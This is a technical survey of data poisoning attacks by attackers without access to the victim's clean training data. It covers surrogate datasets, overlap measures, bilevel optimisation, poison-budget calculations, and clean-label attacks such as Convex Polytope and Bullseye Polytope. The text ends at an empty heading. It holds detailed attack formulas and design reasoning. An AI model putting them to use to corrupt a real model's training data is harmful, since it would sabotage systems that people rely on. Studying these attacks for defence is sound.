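# Poisoning a model without access to the victim's clean training data

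## What does it mean to poison a model without seeing its training data?

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. A model such as a spam filter or an image classifier contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. Few organisations produce all of those examples themselves. They scrape the web, accept contributions from users or download what others have gathered, so anyone who can add to one of these sources can add to the training data. A poisoner adds examples that make the trained model misbehave. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained on web pages whose links at least three Reddit users had interacted with. An attacker with a few Reddit accounts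 could have added pages to that collection.

The victim is the party that trains the model, and the clean training set, D, is the victim's data without the poisons. Many published attacks assume the attacker can read all of D while making the poisons. But an attacker can add to a training set without being able to read it. For example, someone can post a photograph for a scraper to find without knowing what else is in the training set.

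Whether the attacker can read D depends partly on who trains the model. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three arrangements. The victim may train a model from scratch on data from outside sources, or fine-tune one, which means taking a model that someone else has trained and training it further on a smaller set. In both cases, the victim runs the training and the attacker only supplies examples. In the third arrangement, the victim gives the training data to a contractor who trains the model, so a malicious contractor can read D.

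Poisoning alters the data a model is trained on, whereas evasion alters an input to a finished model, for instance by adding faint noise to a picture until the classifier gets it wrong. Keynote slides from sAIfer Lab (2025) still sort attacks by this distinction. An evader works against a fixed decision boundary, the border in the space of possible inputs where the model's answer changes, while a poisoner has to predict the boundary that will result when the victim trains on data that include the poisons. A poisoner also cannot count on being able to query the victim's model and learn from the answers, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) note in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*. However, poisoning can change how a model classifies inputs that the attacker cannot alter. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, mention someone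 who wants a malware detector to block a competitor's harmless app. This attacker cannot rewrite the app, but may be able to influence what the detector learns.

Poisoning attacks have different goals. A targeted attack aims to make the trained model misclassify one chosen, unmodified input. Zhu and colleagues, for example, try to make the model classify a particular photograph of a frog as a ship. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give a chosen output whenever an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, so that a stop sign with the right sticker on it is classified as a speed-limit sign. An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. Jagielski and colleagues classify all of these attacks by which inputs the model should fail on and which it should still handle correctly. An availability attack aims for failure on every input, so the victim can easily notice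 it by testing the model on trusted examples.

Most attackers also face limits on the poisons. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may add or alter. In a clean-label attack, the poisons must carry labels that a human checker would accept as correct. For example, the attacker might take an ordinary picture of a ship (the base example), change its pixels slightly and leave it labelled "ship".

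### The attacker's problem, with the data and without them

Call the set of poisons P. The victim trains on D ∪ P, the clean data and the poisons together. Let L(D ∪ P, θ) be the training loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits those examples, and let A(θ) be the attacker's own loss, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The task is then:

choose P within the budget to minimise A(θ\*),

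where θ\* = arg min over θ of L(D ∪ P, θ).

The second line is the victim's training, which is nested inside the attacker's choice on the first line, so this is a bilevel optimisation. A depends on the attacker's goal. For an availability attack, it is the model's loss on clean held-out examples with the sign reversed, so that minimising A maximises the error. For a targeted attack, it is the loss on the target under the label the attacker wants, and for a backdoor attack, it is the same loss on inputs that carry the trigger. For targeted and backdoor attacks, Cinà and colleagues add the loss on ordinary inputs, since an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep the model accurate elsewhere. Solving the problem takes a lot of computation because every change to P produces a different trained model, and the attacker must either retrain or estimate what retraining would do.

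An attacker without D cannot compute the second line at all, and puts substitute data D' in its place:

choose P within the budget to minimise A(θ'),

where θ' = arg min over θ of L(D' ∪ P, θ).

The model with parameters θ' is the surrogate model. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) writes the problem in this form from the start. The attacker splits the substitute data into two disjoint parts, trains the surrogate on one part plus the poisons, and uses the other part to measure the poisons' effect. The attacker then adds the finished P to D, which was not used to compute P.

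Poisons that work on the surrogate may fail on the victim's model for several reasons. Suciu and colleagues point out that the poisons may exploit a gap in D' that D does not have. Suppose D' has hardly any pictures of frogs on water. A few altered ships can then make the surrogate label that region of input space "ship", while dozens of real frogs on water in D keep the victim's model labeling it "frog". The poisons can also have less influence than the attacker expects, because they may be a smaller share of the victim's training data. A hundred poisons make up about 9% of the surrogate's training data if D' has 1,000 examples, but only about 0.2% of the victim's if D has 50,000. Neural networks also learn their own internal description of each input, called its features. Two networks trained on different data will describe the same picture differently, so poisons that are close to the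 target in the surrogate's features may be far from it in the victim's.

The attacker cannot see any of this. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of triggered inputs, for which the model gives the output the attacker wanted. An attacker without access to the victim's model can measure this rate only on the surrogate. The rate measured there is called the perceived success, and the actual success, on the victim's model, may be much lower.

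The formula describes attacks that compute their poisons from data. Some backdoor attacks instead stamp a fixed pattern on a few examples and change their labels. These attacks involve no optimisation, so not having D matters far less.

### How much the attacker may know

At the top of the scale, the attacker has all of D, which is realistic when the victim trains on a public dataset. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) studies attackers who tamper with a model's parameters before the victim fine-tunes it. It also justifies studying full access to the data, because secrecy is a poor defence and an attack with full data shows the most the attacker could achieve.

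An attacker with less access has only some of the victim's real examples. An attacker with even less has only a disjoint substitute, which is a sample from the same distribution (the same underlying source of examples) that shares no examples with D. Jagielski and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, who has a separate auxiliary dataset, enough computing power to train a comparable model and, in most of their work, knowledge of the victim's architecture, but none of the actual training points. *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (2018) gives a practical way to get such a sample for malware, using honeypots, which are decoy machines that attract malicious programs.

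A less informed attacker has only data from a related domain. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* calls this domain shift and assumes a proxy dataset for a similar task. Film reviews, for example, would be a proxy for product reviews. The least informed attacker has no data at all, but still knows something. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to the term "zero knowledge" because anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals.

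These cases are ordered by how close the attacker's knowledge is to D, not necessarily by how dangerous the attacker is. An attacker with 1% of D may have too little data to train a usable surrogate, while one with a disjoint sample as large as D can train a surrogate about as accurate as the victim's own model. Theorists often distinguish only between an oblivious adversary, who chooses the corruption before the training sample is drawn, and an adaptive adversary, who chooses it after seeing the sample.

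Biggio and Roli classify attackers by which of four things they know: the training data, the features (the measurements by which the model represents an input), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a perfect-knowledge attack, the attacker knows all four. In a limited-knowledge attack with surrogate data (LK-SD), the attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or the trained parameters. The attacker collects a surrogate dataset from a similar source, ideally from the same distribution, and estimates the parameters by training on it. Biggio and Roli also allow the attacker to label the surrogate data by querying the victim's classifier. This suits evasion better than poisoning, because the model a poisoner attacks usually does not exist yet.

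Their third label, LK-SL (limited knowledge with surrogate learners), has two definitions. *Wild Patterns* uses it for an attacker who lacks both the training data and the algorithm. The paper by Muñoz-González and colleagues, which Biggio and Roli co-authored, uses it for an attacker who has the real training data and lacks only the algorithm. An LK-SL result is therefore evidence about attacks without the training data only if it uses the *Wild Patterns* definition.

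The FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues describes an attacker along four dimensions. Features are the parts of the input representation that the attacker knows. Algorithms are the learning methods the attacker uses to craft poisons, which may differ from the victim's. Instances are the labelled training examples available to the attacker, and Leverage is the set of features the attacker can modify. The model separates these dimensions because an attacker can know much about one part of a real system and little about another. A commercial malware detector, for example, may have a published architecture, private training data and a feature set of which only half is known, so neither "white box" nor "black box" describes the attacker's knowledge of it.

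The relevant dimension here is Instances. Suciu and colleagues divide it into three questions: whether the attacker knows the entire training set, whether the attacker knows part of it, and whether the known examples suffice to train a robust classifier. The third question concerns the quality of the surrogate, and its answer could be yes even when the other two answers are no. The dimension therefore covers both a subset of D and an independent approximation of D, so a single percentage cannot describe every position along it.

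### Two ways to count overlap

Overlap means the examples that D and D' have in common. Papers report it as a percentage, which is hard to interpret unless the paper says what it is a percentage of. Zhu and colleagues, for example, train the attacker's surrogates on images 1 to 2,400 of each class in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They train the victims on three different ranges.

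| Victim's images, per class | Images shared with the attacker | Share of the victim's set | Share of the attacker's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,800 | 2,400 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,201 to 3,600 | 1,200 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,401 to 4,800 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The paper labels both of the first two settings "50%", which is correct for coverage, the share of the victim's set that the attacker holds (|D' ∩ D| / |D|). But in the first setting, all of the surrogate's training data is also in the victim's set, which is twice as large. In the second, half of the attacker's images are not in the victim's set. The first victim also has twice as many training images as the second, so a difference in attack success between the two could come from the size of the victim's set rather than the overlap. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) avoids this ambiguity in its own test by giving both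 sides 2,400 images per class, which makes the overlap the same percentage of either set.

### What tends to change along with overlap

Dataset size is the easiest factor to confuse with overlap between the attacker's and victim's data. If an experimenter lowers the overlap from 100% to 10% by removing examples from the attacker's set, the attacker also has only a tenth as much data, so a weaker attack may only reflect a badly trained surrogate. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) treats the number of surrogate examples as a separate parameter, with all of them drawn from the victim's distribution. A poisoning experiment can keep size constant by replacing each removed example with a new one from the same distribution.

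An attacker's substitute data can share no examples with the victim's training data and still come from the same distribution. Splitting one benchmark at random produces two such sets, because their examples come from the same cameras, years and labellers. Data that an outsider collects independently will rarely match the victim's that closely. A result at "0% overlap" within one benchmark is therefore evidence about a disjoint substitute, but only weak evidence about an attacker with data from a related domain.

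The percentages in the table all refer to the pretraining data, but the poisons go into the fine-tuning data. In the standard set-up of Zhu and colleagues, the victim's network first learns general features from 48,000 pretraining images, and the victim then fine-tunes it on 500 others. The percentages of Aghakhani and colleagues also refer to the pretraining data. Their usual attacker knows the entire pretraining set but nothing of the fine-tuning set except the poisons. Since D is defined here as the data into which the poisons go, that attacker has almost no coverage of D, even in the setting that looks like full knowledge. In their zero-overlap test, the attacker has none of the pretraining data either.

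These distinctions matter for private malware collections, for example. A security company may train its detector on programs from its customers' machines and publish none of them. An attacker can collect malware with honeypots or from VirusTotal, an online service that scans suspicious files. Muñoz-González and colleagues name both as sources that defenders also use. The attacker's sample therefore comes from a similar source, but it is often small and its coverage is unknown. The company's engineers also label any program the attacker submits, so the poisons have to work with clean labels.

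Data scraped from the web present almost the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues describe an attacker who posts altered images and waits for a scraper to collect them. Such an attacker can read most of the pages that the scraper reads, but does not know which pages the victim kept, which filters it used or when it made the selection. If the attacker copies ten times as much data as the victim kept and happens to include all of the victim's data, coverage is 100%, but the victim never used nine tenths of D'.

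## How does an attacker build a substitute for the missing data?

An attacker who cannot read D usually designs poisons that work on a surrogate model and plants them in the hope that they will also work on the victim's. Cinà and colleagues call this a black-box transfer attack, and reported in 2022 that most poisoning attacks on systems the attacker could not inspect took this form. The attacker collects and labels a sample, trains one or more surrogate models on it, optimises the poisons against them, and estimates how often the poisons will succeed, with each step adding its own error.

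### From a sample to a set of poisons

The substitute data D' can differ from D by chance or because they come from a different source. Chance differences shrink as the sample grows. For example, an average over 400 examples has half the random error of an average over 100. More data does not reduce a difference in source, such as when the attacker collects last year's malware and the victim trains on this year's. The attacker also has to guess which label the victim would give each example. Muñoz-González and colleagues note that labelling errors are common in malware from online services such as VirusTotal. If the victim's analysts correct those labels and the attacker does not, the surrogate learns a different boundary from the victim's model.

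A surrogate trained on D' will differ somewhat from the victim's model, and this matters if the difference misdirects the poisons. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed the problem by treating the attacker's objective as linear over small changes. Let g be the direction in which moving a poison helps the attacker fastest on the victim's model, with a length ‖g‖ equal to the rate of improvement. Let ĝ be the same direction computed on the surrogate. The attacker moves the poison a small distance ε along ĝ, and the gain on the victim's model is approximately

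ε ‖g‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between g and ĝ. An attacker with D would follow g itself and gain ε‖g‖. An angle of 60° therefore halves the gain, and an angle of 90° removes it. The attacker can reduce the angle by training a better surrogate, but ‖g‖ depends on the victim's model.

The third factor Demontis and colleagues identify is how much the attacker's objective varies from one training sample to another. A complex surrogate produces an objective with many small dips, some of which exist only because of the particular examples in D'. A poison optimised into one of these dips can fail even against the same kind of model trained on different data. In their tests on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, simpler surrogates were clearly better for evasion attacks. For poisoning, the attacker's objective was fairly stable for most models, so the angle φ mattered more. The best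 surrogates generally had about as much regularisation (a penalty on large parameters that keeps a model simple) as the victim's model. Attackers of image classifiers often optimise against several surrogates at once, so that the poisons do not depend on the quirks of one.

Optimising a poison means working out how the trained model would change if the poison moved. Training ends at parameters where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Moving a poison x slightly upsets this balance, and the parameters have to shift until the gradient is zero again. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and M the matrix of its mixed derivatives with respect to the parameters and x. Let a be the gradient of the attacker's loss A with respect to the parameters. Then

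change in parameters per unit change in x = −H⁻¹M,

change in A per unit change in x = −aᵀH⁻¹M.

The attacker moves x a little in the direction that lowers A, retrains the surrogate and repeats. Without D, the attacker has to compute all three quantities from D' and the current poisons.

Large neural networks have too many parameters for anyone to invert H exactly. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid the inversion by running the surrogate's training updates backwards and accumulating the derivative along the way. Others approximate it, which adds an error unrelated to the missing data. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski and colleagues tried a shortcut that treats the victim's training as a single step. They attacked chosen groups of faces in a gender classifier and measured how much the error on those groups rose. When the victim trained only the last layer of its network,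 mislabelling examples raised the error by an average of 8.4 percentage points, and the shortcut raised it by 15.5. A slower method that approximates H raised it by 38.6 points, but took 5.4 hours per attack instead of about 40 seconds. When the victim trained every layer, the shortcut raised the error by 18.2 points, less than the 23.5 points from mislabelling.

The attacker then has to test whether the poisons work. Testing them on the surrogate used to craft them overestimates their success, so a careful attacker holds out part of D', trains fresh surrogates on it together with the poisons, and counts how often the attack succeeds. The poisons need to make up the same share of the data as they will in the victim's training set, so the attacker must estimate the size of D. Even if 20 independent trials all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Surrogates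 trained on parts of one sample are also not independent, so if D' comes from the wrong source, they will all have the same flaw and the test will not detect it.

### What ignorance costs in a simple case

We can use a small example to calculate how much harder the attack is without D. Suppose a victim classifies inputs by a single number, x. Inputs labelled "−" follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, written N(−1,1), and inputs labelled "+" follow N(+1,1). The victim has 1,000 examples of each class and sets the threshold midway between the two class averages. The attacker wants the model to misclassify a "+" input at x = 0.1, so the threshold has to move above 0.1. The attacker adds points at x = 3 with the label "−", which raises the average of the "−" class and therefore the threshold.

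Suppose first that the attacker knows that the class averages in D are exactly −1 and +1, so the clean threshold is 0. With k poisons, the "−" average becomes (−1,000 + 3k)/(1,000 + k), and the threshold becomes

2k/(1,000 + k).

This exceeds 0.1 when k is greater than 100/1.9 = 52.6, so 53 poisons are enough. More generally, a shift of s requires k = 1,000s/(2 − s).

An attacker who knows only the two distributions cannot be sure that the clean threshold is 0, because the victim's examples are a random sample. Each class average has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, so the clean threshold, which is the midpoint between them, has a standard deviation of √(1/2,000) = 0.0224. Since 53 poisons move the threshold by only 0.1007, they would work on about half of the samples the victim might have drawn. To succeed with 95% probability, the attacker has to allow for a clean threshold 1.645 standard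 deviations below 0. This adds 0.037 to the required shift and raises the number of poisons to 74.

Now suppose the attacker does not know the means and has only a disjoint sample of 100 examples per class. A threshold estimated from this sample has a standard deviation of √(1/200) = 0.0707. The difference between the attacker's threshold and the victim's has a standard deviation of √(1/200 + 1/2,000) = 0.0742, because both samples contribute random error. If the attacker's threshold is 0, the safety margin is 1.645 × 0.0742 = 0.122, and the attacker needs 125 poisons.

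| What the attacker knows | Standard deviation of the error about the clean threshold | Shift needed | Poisons | Share of the poisoned training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clean threshold is 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 53 | 2.6% |
| The two distributions | 0.0224 | 0.137 | 74 | 3.6% |
| A disjoint sample of 100 per class | 0.0742 | 0.222 | 125 | 5.9% |

The figures of 74 and 125 are slightly too high because they ignore how the poisons dilute the clean "−" points and, with them, some of the random error. Allowing for this gives 73 and 121. The sample the attacker happens to draw has a larger effect. The attacker would add about 80 poisons if the sample's threshold were one standard deviation too high, and about 170 if it were one standard deviation too low.

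The attacker can therefore make up for not knowing D by adding more poisons, and the number needed depends more on the size of the substitute than on how much of D it covers. With a disjoint sample of 1,000 per class, as large as the victim's own, the attacker would need 83 poisons, nine more than someone who knows the distributions exactly. The extra poisons also do little visible harm, since the error rate on ordinary inputs is 16.5% at a threshold of 0.222, compared with 15.9% at a threshold of 0.

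All of these figures are for an attacker who knows how many examples the victim has. If the victim had 10,000 examples per class, even an attacker who knew the clean threshold would need 527 poisons.

The example also favours the attacker because the threshold has to move in only one direction, the attacker knows which, and pushing it too far still counts as a success. With a model that has thousands of parameters, the attacker may have to change a particular combination of them. If the surrogate gives the wrong combination, adding more poisons only pushes the model further in the wrong direction.

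### Regression, where averages are enough

Linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, resembles the threshold example. The fitted model depends on D only through the number of examples, the averages of the features and the response, and the covariances among them. The matrices H and M in the attacker's calculation depend on D in the same way. A substitute with roughly the same averages and covariances therefore does not have to contain any of the victim's records.

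Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, tested such attacks on models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. These availability attacks were meant to raise the model's mean squared error on new records. The researchers took 1,400 records from each dataset and divided them into thirds for training, validation and testing, which gave the victim about 467 training records. An attacker with full knowledge computed the poisons from the victim's training set, while an attacker without access to that set used a substitute but still knew the features and the learning algorithm.

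They compared two ways of making poisons. The optimised attack moves the poisons step by step, as described above, and usually adjusts their response values as well as their features. The statistical attack only needs estimates of the mean and covariance of the data. It draws points from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance, rounds every feature to an end of its range, and sets the response to whichever extreme gives the larger loss. The attacker queries the model to choose that extreme, and an attacker who cannot query the model would have to query the surrogate instead.

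The table gives the victim's error under poisons made from the substitute, divided by its error under poisons made from the real training set. A value below 1 means that the attack was weaker without the real training set. LASSO and ridge are two common forms of linear regression that penalise large weights.

| Dataset | Attack | LASSO | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin doses | Optimised | 1.092 | 1.301 |
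| Warfarin doses | Statistical | 0.971 | 0.927 |
| Loans | Optimised | 1.028 | 1.100 |
| Loans | Statistical | 1.110 | 0.989 |
| House prices | Optimised | 1.779 | 0.479 |
| House prices | Statistical | 1.034 | 0.886 |

Nine of the 12 ratios are within 12% of 1, and in seven cases the attacker with the substitute did better than the one with the real data. This does not mean that lacking the real data helps, because the optimised attack stops at the first set of poisons that small changes cannot improve. That set may not be the best one, so the result with full knowledge is not an upper limit. The results are also averages over only five runs.

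Both extreme values came from the house price data. Jagielski and colleagues don't explain them, but the large number of features relative to records may be responsible. After they converted categories into numbers, each house had 275 features, and the training set had only about 467 records. Covariance estimates from so few records vary a lot between samples, so two training sets from the same source can lead to quite different poisons. Even at the worst ratio, 0.479, the attack may still be serious. With full knowledge, the optimised attack multiplied the ridge model's error on house prices by as much as 60, and half of that would still ruin the model.

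The passage that reports these ratios doesn't give the size of the substitute or its overlap with D. The experiments used 1,400 of the house dataset's 1,460 records, so a disjoint substitute as large as the victim's training set would have had to include records set aside for validation or testing. The results are therefore good evidence that the poisons work on a different training set, but weaker evidence that they work for an attacker whose data doesn't overlap with D.

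Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) later introduced another black-box attack on regression in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* and applied it to a medical case. They also tested a defence on 26 datasets and concluded that it effectively mitigates both their attack and earlier ones.

### Fairness, where too many poisons become visible

An attacker may want to make a model treat one group of people worse without making it noticeably less accurate. This is harder than raising the error everywhere, because extra poisons can reveal the attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) studied classifiers that grant or deny a favourable outcome to members of a privileged and an unprivileged group. Their attacker looks for poisons that make the model deny the outcome to more of the unprivileged group and grant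 it to more of the privileged group. The attacker's objective weights the two groups equally, whatever their sizes.

Solans and colleagues first used artificial datasets of 2,000 records, split into 50% for training, 30% for validation and 20% for testing, so the victim trained on 1,000. The attacker with full knowledge optimised the poisons against the victim's own model. The attacker without the victim's training data trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on separate data from the same generator and never queried the victim's model. The experiment was run ten times at each of ten distances between the groups. Both attackers made the model's decisions more unequal at every distance, with a moderate effect on accuracy. Most of the change came from privileged people wrongly receiving a favourable outcome.

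They then used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, that researchers often use to study predictions of reoffending. The two attacks had similar effects as long as the poisons made up less than about 20% of the data. Above that level, the attack with full knowledge continued its steady trend, while the attack with substitute data became erratic. It sometimes made the model even more unfair, but it also reduced accuracy so sharply that the victim could easily have noticed. Not having D therefore hurt the attack mainly when the share of poisons was high, where an attacker would be adding more poisons to make up for not having D.

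Solans and colleagues plot these results as curves, so the loss is hard to quantify. Their experiments also show that the choice of surrogate matters. Poisons optimised against logistic regression strongly affected other classifiers such as support vector machines and naive Bayes, but had weaker effects on decision trees and random forests. Those models divide the inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, so a smooth linear surrogate predicts their response poorly.

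### Subpopulations, where the surrogate has to find the right group

In the subpopulation attacks of Jagielski and colleagues, the attacker tries to make the model fail on one group of similar inputs and work normally on the rest. The attacker uses the surrogate mainly to choose that group. The attacker trains the surrogate on the auxiliary data, runs each auxiliary example through it, and records the features from one of its last layers. The attacker then compresses these features to a few numbers per example, sorts the examples into 100 clusters, and picks one. The poisons are auxiliary examples from that cluster, all with the same wrong label.

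The researchers kept the victim's training data, the attacker's auxiliary data and the test data separate. For CIFAR-10, they split the 50,000 training images evenly between the victim and the attacker. They gave each side 7,000 photographs in the face experiments and 12,500 film reviews in the text experiments. The attacker's substitute data therefore came from the same distribution as the victim's data and was equally large.

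The attack worked well on images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the victim retrained every layer of a large pretrained network. With one poison for each member of the cluster, about 180 on average, the error on the five worst-affected clusters rose by 61.6 percentage points, while accuracy on other images fell by only 1.3 points. The researchers chose these five clusters by measuring the damage on the test set, which an attacker could not do in advance, so someone who had to attack a particular cluster should expect less damage.

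Film reviews were harder to poison. When the victim retrained all of its language model, one poison per member raised the error on the five worst-affected clusters by 12.9 points. Doubling the number of poisons did help here, bringing the increase to 30.3 points.

The attacker in these experiments sees only the auxiliary data, so the experiments cannot show what access to D would add. Jagielski and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with clusters based on features from ResNet-50, a different network, which shows what the attacker loses by not knowing the victim's architecture. The table gives the average rise in error, in percentage points, for the five worst-affected clusters.

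| Network that supplied the features | 0.5 poisons per member | 1 poison per member | 2 poisons per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture as the victim | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 16.1 |

With the wrong architecture, four times as many poisons made almost no difference. A likely reason is that the ResNet-50 clusters do not match the groups of examples that the victim's network treats alike, so the poisons are spread over several of those groups and outnumber the clean examples in few of them.

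When the attacker does know the groups, theory suggests that the missing data are only a small handicap. Jagielski and colleagues consider learners that decide on each group separately, using only the examples in that group. Let n be the size of D and s the smallest group's share of the distribution, so D contains about sn members of that group. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−sn/2), an attack with fewer than 2sn poisons can make the learner return its clean model at most half of the time. For a group with six expected members, the attack needs fewer than 12 poisons and the probability is at least 95%. The attacker only has to know the group, its share and the size of D. As in the threshold example, the extra poisons cover the chance that D contains more members of the group than expected. However, real networks do not decide on each group in isolation, and even two poisons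 per member never reduced a group's accuracy to zero in the experiments.

Mislabelling examples is also a fairly weak way to poison a group. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (Rose, Suya and Evans, 2023) used stronger attacks on linear classifiers. The attacker first builds a model that misclassifies the chosen group, then searches for poisons that lead the victim's training to that model. The paper found that a group is much easier to attack if this model fits the clean data almost as well as the victim's clean model does. The attacker had the clean training data, so it could compute the difference in fit exactly. This is a difference between two average losses, so an attacker with a disjoint sample could estimate it and use the estimate to choose an easy group. But the experiments do not test whether the stronger attacks keep their advantage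 when the attacker computes the poisons from substitute data.

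## How much does a targeted image attack lose when the data overlap less?

A targeted attack on an image classifier has to change the label the model gives one photograph, usually with a handful of clean-label poisons. The attacker has to predict how the victim's network will represent a particular image, which depends on the data it was trained on, so averages and covariances are not enough. Experiments on two such attacks, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, vary how much of those data the attacker has.

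Both attacks assume that the victim fine-tunes a pretrained network, also called transfer learning. Most of the network is a feature extractor, f, which turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x). In linear transfer learning, the victim freezes f and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, using a small fine-tuning set. In end-to-end transfer learning, the victim also retrains f.

### Feature collision, for an attacker who knows the network

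Both attacks grew out of a simpler one called feature collision, which Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. The attacker chooses a target t, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base example b, such as a photograph of a dog. The attacker then looks for a picture p that still looks like the dog but has the features of the fish:

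p = arg min over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the picture's features towards the target's, the second keeps its pixels close to the base example, and β sets the balance between them. A human checker labels p "dog". When the victim trains the linear classifier, the decision boundary has to rotate to put p on the dog side. Because the fish has almost the same features as p, it usually ends up on that side too.

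The attacker here knows the network and its parameters but has none of the training data. Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a public network, with a victim who trained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They targeted 1,099 test photographs one at a time, each time adding a single poison image made from another test photograph. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had more weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801), so the classifier could fit every example, including the poison.

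An attacker who knows f therefore does not need D. This is realistic because many victims download a public network, which the attacker can download too. Overlap matters when the victim has pretrained a network privately, because the attacker then has to craft the poisons on surrogates.

### Convex Polytope, for an attacker who does not

As a remedy, Zhu and colleagues tried making several poisons collide with the target in several surrogates at once. Each poison has to match hundreds or thousands of feature values in every surrogate, so the optimiser tends to leave visible traces of the target in the picture. The collisions also tend not to carry over to a new network. Even when the surrogates had the same pretraining data as the victims, this version succeeded at most half of the time against any victim.

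Their alternative, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the target's features lie in the convex hull of the poisons' features, any linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship".

The proof is short. Let h(x) be the classifier's score for "ship" minus its score for some other class. For a linear classifier, h(x) = w·f(x) + v, where w is a list of weights and v is a constant. Suppose f(t) = c₁f(p₁) + … + cₖf(pₖ). Because the coefficients add up to 1,

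h(t) = c₁h(p₁) + … + cₖh(pₖ).

If the classifier labels every poison "ship", each term on the right is zero or positive and at least one is positive, so h(t) is positive. The same holds for every other class, so the classifier labels the target "ship" too. Conversely, if the target is outside the hull, a flat boundary can separate it from the poisons, so some linear classifier will label the poisons "ship" and the target something else.

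Five points span at most four dimensions, whereas a picture's features usually number in the hundreds, so the target will hardly ever lie exactly inside the hull in the victim's network. The attack relies on near misses. If r is the gap between f(t) and the nearest point of the hull, then

h(t) = c₁h(p₁) + … + cₖh(pₖ) + w·r,

and the attack still succeeds if the weighted average of the poisons' scores is greater than ‖w‖‖r‖ for every other class. The attacker can make r small only in the surrogates. The more the victim's features differ from theirs, the larger r is likely to be for the victim, and this is how less overlap can weaken the attack.

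With m surrogates f₁, …, fₘ and k poisons, the attacker solves

minimise ½ Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ fᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖fᵢ(t)‖²,

where the coefficients cᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1 within each surrogate. Dividing by ‖fᵢ(t)‖² stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. The algorithm repeats three steps up to 4,000 times. It finds the best coefficients for the current pictures, changes the pictures slightly to reduce the sum, and then resets any pixel that has moved more than 0.1 from the base example.

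Every extra surrogate takes up memory, so Zhu and colleagues also varied the ones they had with dropout, which switches off each neuron with a fixed probability (0.2, 0.25 or 0.3 here) and scales up the others to compensate. Switching off a new random set of neurons at every step gives the attacker a slightly different network each time without using more memory. However, all these variants learned from the same images, so they may poorly imitate a victim who trained on different ones. An attacker could also train each surrogate on a different part of D', which neither paper tries.

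### Bullseye Polytope, which puts the target in the middle

Convex Polytope does not move the target any further once it enters the hull, so the target tends to stay near the edge, where a small change in the features can push it out again. In Bullseye Polytope, Aghakhani and colleagues fix every coefficient at 1/k, so the loss reaches zero only when the target's features equal the average of the poisons' features.

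This may sound like feature collision with several poisons, and Zhu and colleagues did describe the collision attack as Convex Polytope with equal coefficients. Aghakhani and colleagues correct them, and a standard identity shows the difference. If f̄ is the average of the poisons' features, then

(1/k) Σⱼ ‖f(pⱼ) − f(t)‖² = ‖f̄ − f(t)‖² + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖f(pⱼ) − f̄‖².

Feature collision minimises the left side, which includes the spread of the poisons around their average. Bullseye Polytope minimises only the first term on the right, so the poisons can stay far from the target as long as their average is close to it. For example, three poisons with features (−2, 1), (2, 1) and (0, −2) and a target at (0, 0) have a Bullseye loss of zero, although each poison is at least two units from the target.

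Equal coefficients also make the attack depend less on any single poison, which the victim's classifier might mislabel. In the formula for h(t), a poison with a coefficient of 0.6 has three times as much influence as it would have among five equal ones. The coefficients that Convex Polytope found for its five poisons had an average entropy of 1.70 bits, which is what about 3.2 equally weighted poisons would have. Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of fixed but unequal coefficients, and the more even sets generally did better, especially against unfamiliar architectures. Fixing the coefficients also cut the time for 4,000 steps from 1,002 minutes to 47.

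Two variants, BP-3x and BP-5x, average each poison's features over three or five random dropout selections at every step, which makes the optimisation less noisy.

### The overlap experiments

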